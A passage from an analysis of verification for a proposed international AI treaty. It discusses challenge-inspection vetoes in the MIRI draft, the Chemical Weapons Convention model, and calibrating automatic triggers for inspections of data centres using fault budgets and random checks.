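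Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry more that nobody will ask for an inspection. They write that formal challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the suspected state had a great-power patron. They propose continuously monitoring indicators such as power grids and chip exports, backed by on-site inspections. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

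The nuclear test ban treaty would let members request on-site inspections at short notice, but only once it enters into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance*. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but each needs the consent of every member of the executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres or the technical body's decision to have its chips switched off. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

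A blocked inspection would be especially dangerous under the MIRI draft. If the council cannot agree, a worried government can only act alone, and the draft recognises that states may take "drastic actions", including pre-emptive ones, to prevent superintelligence. There could then be few steps between a five-day exchange of letters about an unexplained fault and a crisis.

Automatic triggers would provide such a step, but a trigger that responded to single alarms would be useless. In the earlier example, 100,000 enclosures produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, which would use up the MIRI draft's yearly quota of inspections in about a week. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out how to calibrate the triggers. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a simple trigger for its containers, which would have to come in for reinspection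 after losing contact for an agreed number of seconds. That number would have to be fairly large to keep ordinary network faults from triggering reinspections.

It would be better to trigger inspections when a site exceeds its fault budget or when the host's running total passes an agreed share of the threshold. Neither condition requires anyone to guess whether a fault was deliberate. A cheat who knew these triggers could try to stay just below them, so the verifier should also inspect some sites at random.
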